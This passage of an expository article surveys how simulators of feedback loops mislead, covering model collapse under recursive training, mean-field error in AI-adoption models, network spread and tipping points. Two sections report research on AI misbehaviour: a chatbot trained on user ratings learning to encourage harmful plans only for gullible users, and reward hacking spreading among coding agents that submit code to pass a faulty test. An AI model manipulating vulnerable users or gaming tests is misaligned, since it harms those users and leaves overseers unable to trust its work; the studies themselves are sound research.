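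Their language-model experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and so on. Performance got worse when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10 percent of it at each generation.

The theory leaves out any such mixing. The paper's general set-up assigns weights to new model output, the previous generation's data and the original data, but the proofs set the last two weights to zero. This is equivalent to deleting all existing data each time a new model appears. The journal first printed the wrong pair of symbols, which would have left the data unchanged forever. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the line.

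### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing data, where each generation of model trains only on the previous generation's output, with accumulating it, where new output is added to the original data and all earlier output. Replacing keeps the dataset the same size, which makes generations easy to compare, but real training sets have grown, and old web pages mostly stay in them.

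Their theory uses linear regression. The original data follow a straight-line relation between $d$ input features and an output, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation fits that relation by least squares to data labelled by earlier fits, then adds fresh noise to its own predictions to make $T$ new examples. The expected test error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6},\qquad c=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

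After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the first generation's if each new batch of data replaces the old data, but only 1.63 times if the batches accumulate. When they accumulate, the $i$-th batch makes up $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error as the first batch's.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The error then grows like the logarithm of $n$, reaching about 5.2 times its initial value after 100 generations. The extra data greatly slows the growth, but the error stays bounded only if the old data remain.

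They found similar results in trained models. Small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, got steadily worse with replacement. With accumulation, their test loss stayed level or fell, and a model that generates molecular structures also held steady over eight generations. The exception was an image model trained on faces, whose error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. Its later generations kept major features such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories.

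The prediction that errors would grow until models became useless was wrong for models trained on the web. The mathematics was correct for the loop it described, but that loop relied on a seemingly harmless simplification about data storage, which removed the main limit on the error.

### What counts as collapse

Some of the dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require the average loss on real data to rise, whether at all, catastrophically or without limit. Others concern the shape of the output, including vanishing variance, merged or missing categories, lost tails and invented data. One is that additional training data becomes less valuable. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) adds another definition, a loss well above what the same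 amount of natural data would give.

Two groups can therefore read the same graph in opposite ways. In an image-generation experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. The Gaussian theorem is also easy to misread. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected distance diverges because the mean wanders, although many readers would attribute the divergence to the lost tails.

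Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long collapse would take. In the resampling model, the expected number of generations until every item is identical is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. With around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. This estimate is convincing only for total collapse, because with replacement, an item that appears once is as likely to be gone after ten generations from a quadrillion-token dataset as from one of a thousand tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of tails but say the amount is unclear, and they doubt that average performance will fall catastrophically.

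### When collapse returns

A master's thesis by Ott (2025), *Context Collapse*, compares the two standard toy models under both ways of handling data. Ott proves what happens in individual runs, with probability one, and not only on average. With batches of constant size, the results are:

| Toy model | Replacing old data | Accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitting | Variance goes to zero and the mean settles | Mean and variance settle, with variance above zero |
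| Linear regression | Test error grows without limit | Test error settles |

The two models differ in the first column because noise enters them differently. Regression adds noise of the same size every generation, so the fitted coefficients keep wandering, and with three or more inputs they eventually leave any bounded region and never return. In the Gaussian loop, the noise is proportional to the current spread, so it shrinks to zero as the variance does. An average therefore describes the regression loop fairly well but the Gaussian loop poorly.

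Replacement need not destroy the Gaussian's variance if each generation draws enough samples. With $M_i$ samples in generation $i$, Ott shows that the variance goes to zero exactly when the sum of all the $1/M_i$ is infinite, so linear growth in $M_i$ is too slow to prevent collapse. Growth of $M_i=20+i\log i$ is also too slow, because the sum of $1/(i\log i)$ is infinite. Ott treats this growth as fast enough in simulations, where almost no runs collapsed in 2,000 generations, but by Ott's theorem those runs must collapse eventually. The sum grows too slowly for any feasible simulation to show it.

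Real training sets usually receive some new human data too. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a Gaussian loop in which each new batch mixes real and generated samples and the model cannot tell them apart. Let $\alpha_t$ be the generated fraction of batch $t$, and $w_t$ the batch's share of all data collected so far. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

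$$\sum_t (1-\alpha_t)\,w_t=\infty.$$

Any fixed fraction of real data, however small, satisfies this condition. If all batches are the same size, a fraction that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ also satisfies it, but one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ does not.

This guarantee can still reassure people too much, because convergence may take impractically long. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean shrinks as fast as with purely real data, up to a constant. Above half, it shrinks like $N^{-2(1-\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total amount of data. Halving it then takes 32 times as much data when 90 percent of each batch is generated, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99 percent. A short simulation can instead cause too much alarm, because the error may rise before it falls. In one of Turgeman and Tirer's set-ups with 90 percent generated data, it first rises by 25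 percent. They also retrained an image model in this way, and when a large fraction of the data was generated, its quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, return to replacement and ask how much outside data would prevent collapse. They cover exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes coin flips, bell curves and many others. Each generation fits the parameters $\theta$ to $M$ samples from the previous fit, plus $m$ samples from an outside source $q$. For large $M$, with time measured in units of $M$ generations, the parameters follow a stochastic differential equation

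$$d\theta = A(\theta)\,d\tau + dW,$$

where $A$ is a systematic pull and $dW$ is random noise that depends on the current parameters. If the loop has a stable long-run distribution and uses no prior, its density is proportional to $e^{-2m D(q\Vert\theta)}$, where $D$ measures how far the model is from the outside source.

In some of these models, a single outside sample per generation is enough to prevent collapse, even as the sample size $M$ goes to infinity. With a billion samples, the outside sample has little effect in each generation, but the random drift is also tiny, and both effects need about $M$ generations to become large. An infinite-sample simulator leaves out both. A prior, which nudges the fit toward plausible values, can also prevent collapse, but not always. With a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, and an exponential prior, the fitted average still goes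 to zero unless some outside data are added.

A model that avoids collapse can still be far from the truth, however. With a fair coin and one outside flip per generation, the formula gives a long-run probability of heads that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model never gets permanently stuck on heads or tails, but its probability of heads is as likely to be near 5 percent as near 50. Reducing the typical error to 5 percentage points takes about 50 outside flips per generation, whether the model generates a thousand flips of its own or a billion.

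Developers often keep only the generated samples that look best. If their standard for "best" is too narrow, the model can collapse even when they keep all earlier data. For example, a hospital might check synthetic records against its own patients, who represent only part of the population. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse a process that, in each round, selects the samples closest to a local target and adds them to all earlier data. They prove that the variance still goes to zero, with an upper bound of about $t^{-\psi}$ for some positive $\psi$.

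The power law arises because each new batch has less variance than the pool and lowers the pool's variance, but by a smaller fraction each time, since the batch is a smaller share of the pool. If the filter keeps the half of samples nearest the mean of a one-dimensional bell curve, the pool's variance falls to about 14 percent of its original value after 10 generations and 2 percent after 100.

Those two figures assume infinitely many samples. Biased selection is a systematic error, so a deterministic simulator can easily show its effect if the programmers included the filter. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies another systematic error, in which truncation alone pushes image-type models progressively away from the real data even when every round includes fresh samples. A developer who adds sampling noise to a simulator but leaves out data curation may fix only the smaller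 problem.

### What a simulator has to report

For the Gaussian loop with 100 samples, a simulator that reports only the average variance gives the second column of this table at best:

| Generation | Average variance | Median variance | Middle 90 percent of runs | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 to 3.5 | 28% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.005 to 3.7 | 16% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.00003 to 1.2 | 6% |

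The median variance across runs shows the problem, and the wider quantiles show how unusual the runs are that keep the average at 1. These quantiles require running the whole loop repeatedly and computing the variance separately for each run. Pooling the samples from all runs before computing the variance hides the problem again.

Rare cases decline faster than even the median variance. On the original curve, 4.6 percent of samples lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance halves and the mean stays put, the share beyond the same cutoffs falls to 0.5 percent. Beyond three of the original standard deviations, it falls from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 45,000. A simulator should therefore measure tail loss directly, by fixing a set of rare cases in advance and tracking how often each generation produces them.

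The choice of which rare cases to track also matters. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image models on pictures of clothing and accessories, mixing fresh real images with generated ones that they had perturbed. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Counting bags would have missed this loss because perturbed images of other items had crossed into the bag category while the real bags spread out.

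Developers can act on an estimate of the time to a threshold, but that time can be defined in more than one way. In the Gaussian loop, the median variance takes 69 generations to fall to one half, yet half of all runs have dipped below one half at least once by about generation 35, and some of them recover. The first crossing matters if a single bad release does the damage, but if only the final model matters, the developer needs the probability that the variance is below the threshold at the end.

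Zhang and colleagues use the second definition. In their main experiments, a run fails if the core of a rare category has less than half its original share after six rounds, and they look for the settings at which 20 percent of runs fail. They also tested replacing the exact random counts with a bell-curve approximation in a simplified model. Across 2,178 combinations of settings, this raised the average error in the predicted failure rate from 0.49 to 1.85 percentage points. A bell curve describes small counts badly, and a category that makes up 2.5 percent of 128 training examples has only about three examples.

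Running the full loop hundreds of times at every setting takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate how a model responds to one round of training and use that to calculate the effect of six. For nine of ten types of generative model, the predicted six-round failure rate was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of the image-generation method DDIM, the error was 16.4 points, because the model's behaviour kept drifting between rounds in a way that single rounds did not show.

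## Mean-field simulators and differences between users

A mean-field simulator treats users as alike, or assumes that their differences don't affect what they choose. When that assumption fails, simulating more users does not reduce the resulting error, because a larger population averages out chance but does not make users alike.

### How an average replaces the individuals

Suppose five of ten employees have a skill of 1 and work alone, while the other five have a skill of 0 and rely on AI. A mean-field simulator stores two numbers, the share of AI users ($x=0.5$) and the average skill ($s=0.5$). It then uses a skill of 0.5 to calculate how well people do without AI, although everyone who works without AI has a skill of 1.

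The missing information is the covariance between using AI and being skilled. Let $a_i$ be 1 if person $i$ uses AI and 0 otherwise. Averaged over everyone,

$$\overline{a_i s_i}=x\,s+\sigma,$$

where the covariance $\sigma$ is negative if AI users are less skilled than average. For the ten employees the left side is 0 and $xs$ is 0.25, so $\sigma=-0.25$. The average skill of the people who work alone is

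$$s_h=s-\frac{\sigma}{1-x},$$

which gives the right answer, 1.

Equations for population averages usually contain unknowns like $\sigma$. An equation for $\sigma$ typically introduces more unknowns, which need their own equations. Modellers stop the chain by assuming a value for one of the unknowns, a step they call closure. The usual mean-field closure is $\sigma=0$, which is exact if everyone has the same skill, or if skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to use AI.

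### The skills and adoption model

Frigerio and colleagues solve their model of skills and AI adoption with and without this closure, so we can see how much difference it makes. The jumps at AI benefits of 0.325 and 0.925 come from the version with $\sigma=0$.

The model starts from individuals. Person $i$ has a skill $s_i$, and the two ways of working pay

$$\pi_{\text{alone}}=b_h s_i,\qquad \pi_{\text{AI}}=b_a-c\,x,$$

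where $b_h$ is the value of skill, $b_a$ is the benefit of AI, and $c$ is the crowding cost. Working alone moves skill toward 1, and using AI moves it toward a floor $\eta$:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=\varepsilon(1-s_i)\ \text{ alone},\qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt}=\varepsilon(\eta-s_i)\ \text{ with AI}.$$

From time to time, each person picks another at random and copies their way of working with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the other person earns. If they earn the same, the probability is one half. People copy the way of working but not the skill behind it, so a novice who imitates an expert working alone may do badly. People also occasionally switch at random.

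Averaging the skill rule needs no closure, because the rule is linear:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\varepsilon\,[\,1-(1-\eta)x-s\,].$$

Adoption is harder. Copying changes something only when the two people work differently, which gives a factor of $x(1-x)$. Copying between equal earners goes in both directions equally often and cancels out. If the population is large and $\beta$ is small, so that the copying rule is nearly a straight line, what remains is

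$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,[\,b_a-c\,x-b_h s_h\,]+m(1-2x),$$

with time in suitable units and $m$ the rate of random switching. This equation needs $s_h$, the average skill of people who work alone, because they are the ones whom AI users compare themselves with. The reduced model substitutes $s$, the average skill of everyone.

Frigerio and colleagues set $b_h=1$, $\eta=0$, $c=0.25$ and $m=0.002$. In equilibrium the average skill is then $1-x$, so a ten-percentage-point rise in AI use lowers the supposed payoff of working alone by 0.1. Crowding lowers the payoff of AI by only 0.025, so AI becomes more attractive by 0.075 relative to working alone, which draws in more users. This feedback is strong enough to create two stable states over most of the range of benefits.

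But the people who still work alone have kept practising, so their skill falls by less than the average. To include this, Frigerio and colleagues add a third equation:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-(\varepsilon+\lambda)\,\sigma-\varepsilon(1-\eta)\,x(1-x),$$

where $\lambda$ is the total rate at which people switch between the two ways of working. The last term describes practice and disuse driving the two groups apart, while switching mixes them again. This equation needs a closure of its own, namely that a person's chance of switching does not depend on their skill. In equilibrium, the skill gap between the groups is

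$$s_h-s_a=(1-\eta)\,\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda},$$

where $s_a$ is the average skill of AI users and $\rho$ compares how quickly skills change with how often people switch. If $\rho=1$, a ten-point rise in AI use lowers the skill of people working alone by only 0.05. AI's relative gain is then 0.025 instead of 0.075, and the range with two stable states shrinks:

| Model | AI use collapses below a benefit of | AI use takes off above a benefit of |
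|---|---|---|
| Average skill only, any $\rho$ | 0.325 | 0.925 |
| With covariance, $\rho\approx1$ | 0.791 | 0.957 |
| With covariance, $\rho\approx1.5$ | 0.881 | 0.967 |

Above $\rho\approx2.8$ the second stable state disappears. Simulations that follow every individual agree with the covariance version. As the population grew from 500 to 4,000 people, the jumps moved closer to the covariance version's predictions and stayed far from the average-skill model's.

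In smaller populations the jumps came a little early, because chance can push a population out of the stable state before that state disappears. Van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, reports a similar result for a computing pipeline where unchecked output added to the load. The pipeline collapsed just below the load that a mean-field formula predicted. However, Van Rooyen programmed the feedback into the pipeline, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether deployed AI systems contain such a loop.

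Suppose a regulator finds nearly everyone using AI when its benefit is 0.6. In the average-skill model, adoption is locked in at over 99 percent and only a drastic intervention could reverse it. With individual skills and $\rho=1$, adoption would fall below 1 percent without any intervention, so the average-skill model wrongly predicts lock-in. At a benefit of 0.94, the average-skill model wrongly has only a high-adoption state, whereas low adoption can persist in the covariance version.

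This can also affect the choice of policy. In the average-skill model, lock-in is possible at crowding costs up to about 0.98, but with $\rho=1$ it is possible only up to about 0.48. Frigerio and colleagues also trace crowding to overlap between AI-assisted outputs, so more varied outputs reduce it. Lowering the cost from 0.25 to 0.10 in this way barely changes the benefit at which AI use takes off, but use then collapses at a benefit of 0.65 instead of 0.79, which makes widespread adoption harder to reverse.

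Whether the average-skill model is good enough for a real workplace depends on $\rho$, which is about 0.7 times the length of time a person typically keeps a choice, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. Frigerio and colleagues use a half-life of about 50 days. If people reconsider daily, $\rho$ is about 0.014 and the average-skill model is nearly right. If they keep their choices for about 72 days, $\rho$ is 1 and the model is badly wrong. These results come from a model with no network, fixed AI performance and no data from actual workers, so they show how large the averaging error can be but not how locked in any workplace is.

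The error can also go the other way. If the most skilled people adopt AI first, $\sigma$ is initially positive, and the average-skill model overestimates the skill of those still working alone. It therefore underestimates how strongly they are drawn to AI, until practice and disuse reverse the difference in skill between the two groups.

### The same average with a different workforce

Frigerio and colleagues also compare three populations that have almost the same AI use and average skill but differ in $\rho$, which is about 0.03, 0.3 and 3. They raise the crowding cost to 1.2, so that there is only one stable state, and choose the benefit of AI for each population so that the covariance version predicts 40 percent adoption. The simulations give 38 to 40 percent, while the average-skill model predicts 45, 81 and 99 percent, respectively. Mean-field error can therefore be large even when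 there is no lock-in to exaggerate.

Average skill is about 0.6 in all three populations. When $\rho$ is 0.03, people switch ways of working so often that their histories even out, and nearly everyone has a skill between 0.4 and 0.8. When $\rho$ is 3, people stick with one way of working long enough for their skills to reach the extremes. The approximate formula Frigerio and colleagues derive then puts about 46 percent of people above 0.9 and 27 percent below 0.1. A hospital checking whether its staff could manage during an AI outage would see the same average in both cases, although in the second, more than a quarter of the staff could do almost nothing unaided.

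A high $\rho$ therefore weakens lock-in but splits the workforce. A policy that encourages people to reconsider their use of AI more often would narrow the split but could worsen lock-in.

An employer can check the $\sigma=0$ assumption without building a simulator, by testing employees without AI and comparing regular users with the rest. In equilibrium the model also implies that

$$s_h-s_a=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{(1-\eta)\,x(1-x)},$$

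whatever rule people follow when they switch. A single survey of skill and AI use could therefore test the model's account of how skills change, if adoption has been steady for long enough and the employer knows how much skill survives prolonged AI use.

### Vulnerable users whom the average hides

Averaging can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its latest conversations.

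In their therapy scenario, each user describes a temptation such as drug use or violence. Most users reward the chatbot for sound advice, but "gameable" users reward it for encouraging them. Another language model wrote a background for each user, with instructions to portray gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages, and it persisted when the backgrounds did not call anyone gullible.

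A simple calculation shows why an average user would not reveal this. Count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and suppose that every user rewards the reply they prefer and punishes the other. With 2 percent gameable users, the average ratings are:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 1.00 |

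Training favours the last row if the conversation contains enough information to tell the users apart. A simulator with one average user offers only the first two options, and sound advice wins until more than half of the population is gameable. In general, if $r(a,u)$ is the rating that user $u$ gives to reply $a$,

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_u[r(a,u)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\max_a r(a,u)\right].$$

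The left side is the best a chatbot can do with one reply for everyone, and the right side is the best it can do with a separate reply for each user. The difference is what it can gain by telling users apart. That gain can come from harmless personalisation as well as manipulation.

During development, paid annotators rate many chatbots. An average rater is a better substitute for these annotators than for users, who reveal much more about themselves to the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

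The main uncertainty is how readily real users reveal that they are gameable. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, and a warning sign appears in 90 percent of conversations with them and 5 percent of conversations with the rest. Then 18 gameable users and 49 others show the sign. Encouraging all 67 would earn 18 positive ratings and 49 negative ones, so the chatbot would do better to give them sound advice. If positive and negative ratings count equally, targeting is rewarded only when the sign is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The simulated backgrounds came from contrasting instructions and may have provided unusually clear signs. But a chatbot that remembers months of conversation can combine many weak signs into a strong one. The experiment shows that training can produce targeting, but because its users were simulated, it cannot show how often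 this would happen with real ones.

A developer who includes vulnerable users in a simulator can still miss harm to them by looking only at overall results. Harming all of the gameable users raises the overall rate of harmful replies by just 2 percentage points. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) were no different from those before training. Small samples can also miss gameable users entirely, since 100 randomly chosen conversations have a 13 percent chance of including none. A developer who suspects targeting should simulate a much larger share of vulnerable users than the population contains, report their results separately, and weight each group by its share of the population when estimating overall rates.

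### Who meets whom

Mean-field simulators also average over contacts. The classic example is an epidemic, whose mathematics also describes the spread of products and rumours. Suppose each of $I$ infectious people has $k$ contacts a day, and each contact with a susceptible person transmits the disease with probability $q$. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a share $S/N$ of those contacts are with the $S$ susceptible people in a population of $N$, so the expected number of new infections is

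$$k\,q\,I\,\frac{S}{N}.$$

This formula holds only if people have similar contact rates and mix thoroughly. Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, tested what happens when these conditions fail. They simulated outbreaks among 200 people in five kinds of network, from one where anyone could meet anyone else to a ring where people met only their nearest neighbours. They gave people either equal or varied contact rates in each network and ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times.

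Clustered contacts slowed the disease, because infectious people kept meeting neighbours who were already infected. Varied contact rates made outbreaks take off faster but infect fewer people in the end, because the people with the most contacts caught the disease early and then recovered or died. The mean-field equation predicted a peak date within the middle 95 percent of simulated outcomes in all ten combinations, but its prediction of how many people would eventually catch the disease fell within that range in only three.

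Some differences mattered little for planning. In a network with a few highly connected people and varied contact rates, infections peaked on average after 44 days at 23.9 percent of the population. The mean-field equation gave 48 days and 27.1 percent. The peak dates of individual outbreaks varied by much more than these four days, with 95 percent falling between day 4 and day 75, so the error in the average would hardly matter to a health service that planned for that range.

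Fitting the mean-field equation to past data can hide the problem. Rahmandad and Sterman fitted it to individual simulated outbreaks, and it typically explained over 98.5 percent of the variation in cumulative cases, even in the wrong kind of network. It did so by distorting its parameters. In the equation, the basic reproduction number $R_0$ (the number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible) and the final infected share $F$ satisfy

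$$R_0=-\frac{\ln(1-F)}{F}.$$

If clustering reduces $F$ from 98 to 85 percent, the $R_0$ estimated with this formula falls from about 4.0 to 2.2, although the disease is just as infectious. Rahmandad and Sterman warn that a well-fitting equation may therefore respond to a policy differently from the network it was fitted to.

They also describe a dispute in which modellers perhaps attributed too much of the disagreement to mixing. In simulations of a smallpox attack, results from a mean-field model favoured mass vaccination, while results from two agent-based models favoured vaccinating the contacts of cases. But the models also differed in population size, attack size and vaccination rate. When the mean-field modellers used the parameters of one of the agent-based models, they closely reproduced its results. Comparing two simulators can show the effect of averaging only if their other assumptions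 match.

### When neighbours become alike

*Learning differential equation models from stochastic agent-based model simulations* (Nardini, Baker and colleagues, 2021) shows how movement can make the mean-field assumption more accurate. The agents live on a square grid, where they move, die, and reproduce into a neighbouring cell if it is empty. The mean-field equation again sets a covariance to zero by assuming that neighbouring cells are independent, so the probability that both are occupied is the product of their separate probabilities.

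When agents moved about 100 times as often as they reproduced, the equation matched the simulation. When they reproduced as often as they moved, offspring stayed near their parents, the agents formed clusters, and the equation no longer matched. The equation predicts the same curve in both cases, apart from the speed of growth, so its output doesn't show when it is wrong. Movement has the same effect as frequent switching in the skills model, because both mix individuals before strong correlations can develop.

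Correlated neighbours can also make a takeover easier. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (Zhang, Lim and Szymanski, 2012) studies a two-word naming game in which a committed minority never changes its word. With full mixing, the minority converts everyone quickly once it exceeds about 10 percent of the population. Below that threshold, the expected time grows exponentially with population size, so takeover practically never happens in a large population. In a sparse random network where agents have four neighbours on average, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Operators who relied on the mean-field threshold would think their platform was safe with 7 percent of its accounts under coordinated control, even if the real network had already passed its tipping point.

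The problem can also be fixed without simulating every account. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski track how often neighbours hold each combination of opinions, which takes nine equations instead of two and reproduces the lower threshold. This works for random networks, where two neighbours of the same agent are seldom neighbours of each other. Tightly clustered groups need a more detailed model.

### Cheating in networks of AI agents

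In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking spreads among AI coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the tests and to report a task they could not complete. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network.

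Forty-four percent of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Neighbours might resemble each other for reasons besides copying, but a smaller experiment controlled what agents saw. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated too. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

A simulator that records only the overall share of cheaters does not show how many agents are exposed to them. Suppose 19 of the 256 agents cheat. If they are scattered at random, about 89 honest agents have a cheating neighbour. If they form one compact patch in Vaid's clustered network, only 18 do. The same overall share can therefore lead to very different numbers of new cheaters in the next round. Someone who finds one cheater should also inspect its neighbours before checking agents at random.

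Cheating reached more agents in random networks (34 percent) than in clustered ones (26 percent), which is consistent with the epidemic simulations. But Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

The networks all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so they do not show what happens when agents differ. In Vaid's smaller experiments, 96 percent of Luna agents cheated after seeing one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A company that used both models equally could enter an average copying rate of 48 percent into its simulator, but neither model would copy at that rate. Cheating might spread through a team of Luna agents and stop wherever Claude agents separated that team from the next.

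The network results are also a reason not to extrapolate a rising curve too far. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

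## Linearized simulators and tipping points

A simulator that tracks every user separately can still mislead if it replaces curved responses with straight lines. This replacement makes the mathematics much easier and is usually accurate close to a resting state. But a tipping point lies some distance from that state, where the straight line may no longer fit.

### What linear stability leaves out

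Let $x$ measure how far a loop has moved from its normal state, at 0, toward a harmful one, at 1, and suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(x-a),$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. Below $a$ the right side is negative, so the loop returns to 0. Above $a$ it is positive, and the loop carries on to 1. The number $a$ is therefore the boundary between two basins of attraction.

Linear stability analysis covers only tiny displacements $x$ from the resting state, for which $x^2$ and $x^3$ are negligible. This leaves $dx/dt\approx-ax$, so a disturbance shrinks like $e^{-at}$ and the resting state is stable for any positive $a$. With $a=0.3$ a small disturbance halves in 2.3 time units, and with $a=0.05$ it takes 14. In a linearized simulator, both systems would appear stable, and the only difference would be that the second recovers six times more slowly.

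A linearized simulator would also predict recovery from a disturbance of any size. With $a=0.05$, a push to 0.06 sends the real system to 1, but the linearized version returns to 0. We can't infer the threshold from the linear recovery rate. Both happen to equal $a$ in this equation, but multiplying the right side by ten makes recovery ten times faster without moving the threshold.

Random disturbances make the difference between the two systems much larger. Picture the state as a ball in a valley whose slope gives the pull toward 0. To escape, the ball has to climb to the ridge at $a$, whose height is

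$$\int_0^a x(1-x)(a-x)\,dx=\frac{a^3}{6}-\frac{a^4}{12}.$$

Call this barrier $B$. If random kicks alone would spread the state with a variance of $2D$ per unit of time, and $D$ is small compared with $B$, Kramers' formula from statistical physics gives the average time to escape as

$$T\approx\frac{2\pi}{a\sqrt{1-a}}\;e^{B/D}.$$

The barrier is in the exponent, so modest changes in it have enormous effects. With $D=0.000005$:

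| | $a=0.3$ | $a=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear recovery rate | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Typical fluctuation around 0 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Barrier | 0.0038 | 0.00002 |
| Average time to escape | over $10^{333}$ | about 7,500 |

From the first system to the second, the recovery rate falls sixfold and the barrier falls about 190-fold. In practice, the first will never escape, but the second probably will if it runs long enough.

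Adding the threshold to a linearized simulator does not fix this. Suppose the programmers keep the linear pull and count a run as tipped when it reaches $a$. Their pull keeps growing up to the threshold, whereas the real pull weakens near the threshold and vanishes at it. For $a=0.05$, they would estimate an average wait before tipping of about 2.8 million time units, several hundred times too long.

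Linearization can also raise false alarms. If $dx/dt=0.01x-x^3$, the state at 0 is unstable, and a simulator linearized there predicts growth without limit. The real system moves to 0.1 or −0.1 and stays there, which may be harmless.

### Slow change, noise and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011), a paper on the climate, distinguishes three causes of tipping. In bifurcation tipping, a slow change in conditions makes the current state unstable. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, although it would have been stable if the change had stopped at any point.

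The cubic equation can show all three. If $a$ slowly falls to zero, the threshold reaches the resting state and the system moves to 1. Raising $a$ to its old value does not bring the system back, because the state at 1 stays stable until $a$ exceeds 1. The model of AI adoption shows the same hysteresis. If $a$ stays at 0.05, noise eventually pushes the system past the threshold. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) calls a single large push past $a$ shock-induced tipping.

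Rate-induced tipping can happen when a platform keeps changing its ranking, so that the state its users would settle into keeps moving. Users trail behind that state, and the threshold, which moves with it, gets closer to them. They can keep up only if the pull toward the moving state can match its speed. With $a=0.3$, the strongest pull anywhere below the threshold is about 0.019, so users tip if the state moves faster than that. In a linearized simulator, the pull keeps growing with distance up to the threshold, and users keep up at any speed below $a^2=0.09$. The simulator therefore wrongly predicts that users will keep up at speeds between 0.019 and 0.09.

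Ashwin and colleagues found the same kind of error in a standard model of tipping, $dx/dt=(x+\lambda)^2-\mu$, where $\lambda$ rises at a steady rate. The system tips once that rate exceeds $\mu$, but the linear estimate of this threshold is $4\mu$ when the tipping radius is set at the edge of the basin. They suggest correcting the estimate with a smaller "effective" tipping radius, but the right radius depends on the nonlinear system that the linear model was supposed to replace.

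A staged rollout can avoid this kind of tipping if the stages are far enough apart. But a test that examines the system only before the change and after everyone has adjusted would miss the danger, because both states are stable.

### Early-warning signals

As $a$ falls toward zero, the system recovers more slowly, its fluctuations widen, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Researchers call this critical slowing down and look for it in data as an early warning of tipping. When $a$ drops from 0.3 to 0.05, the variance rises sixfold, and the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.74 to 0.95.

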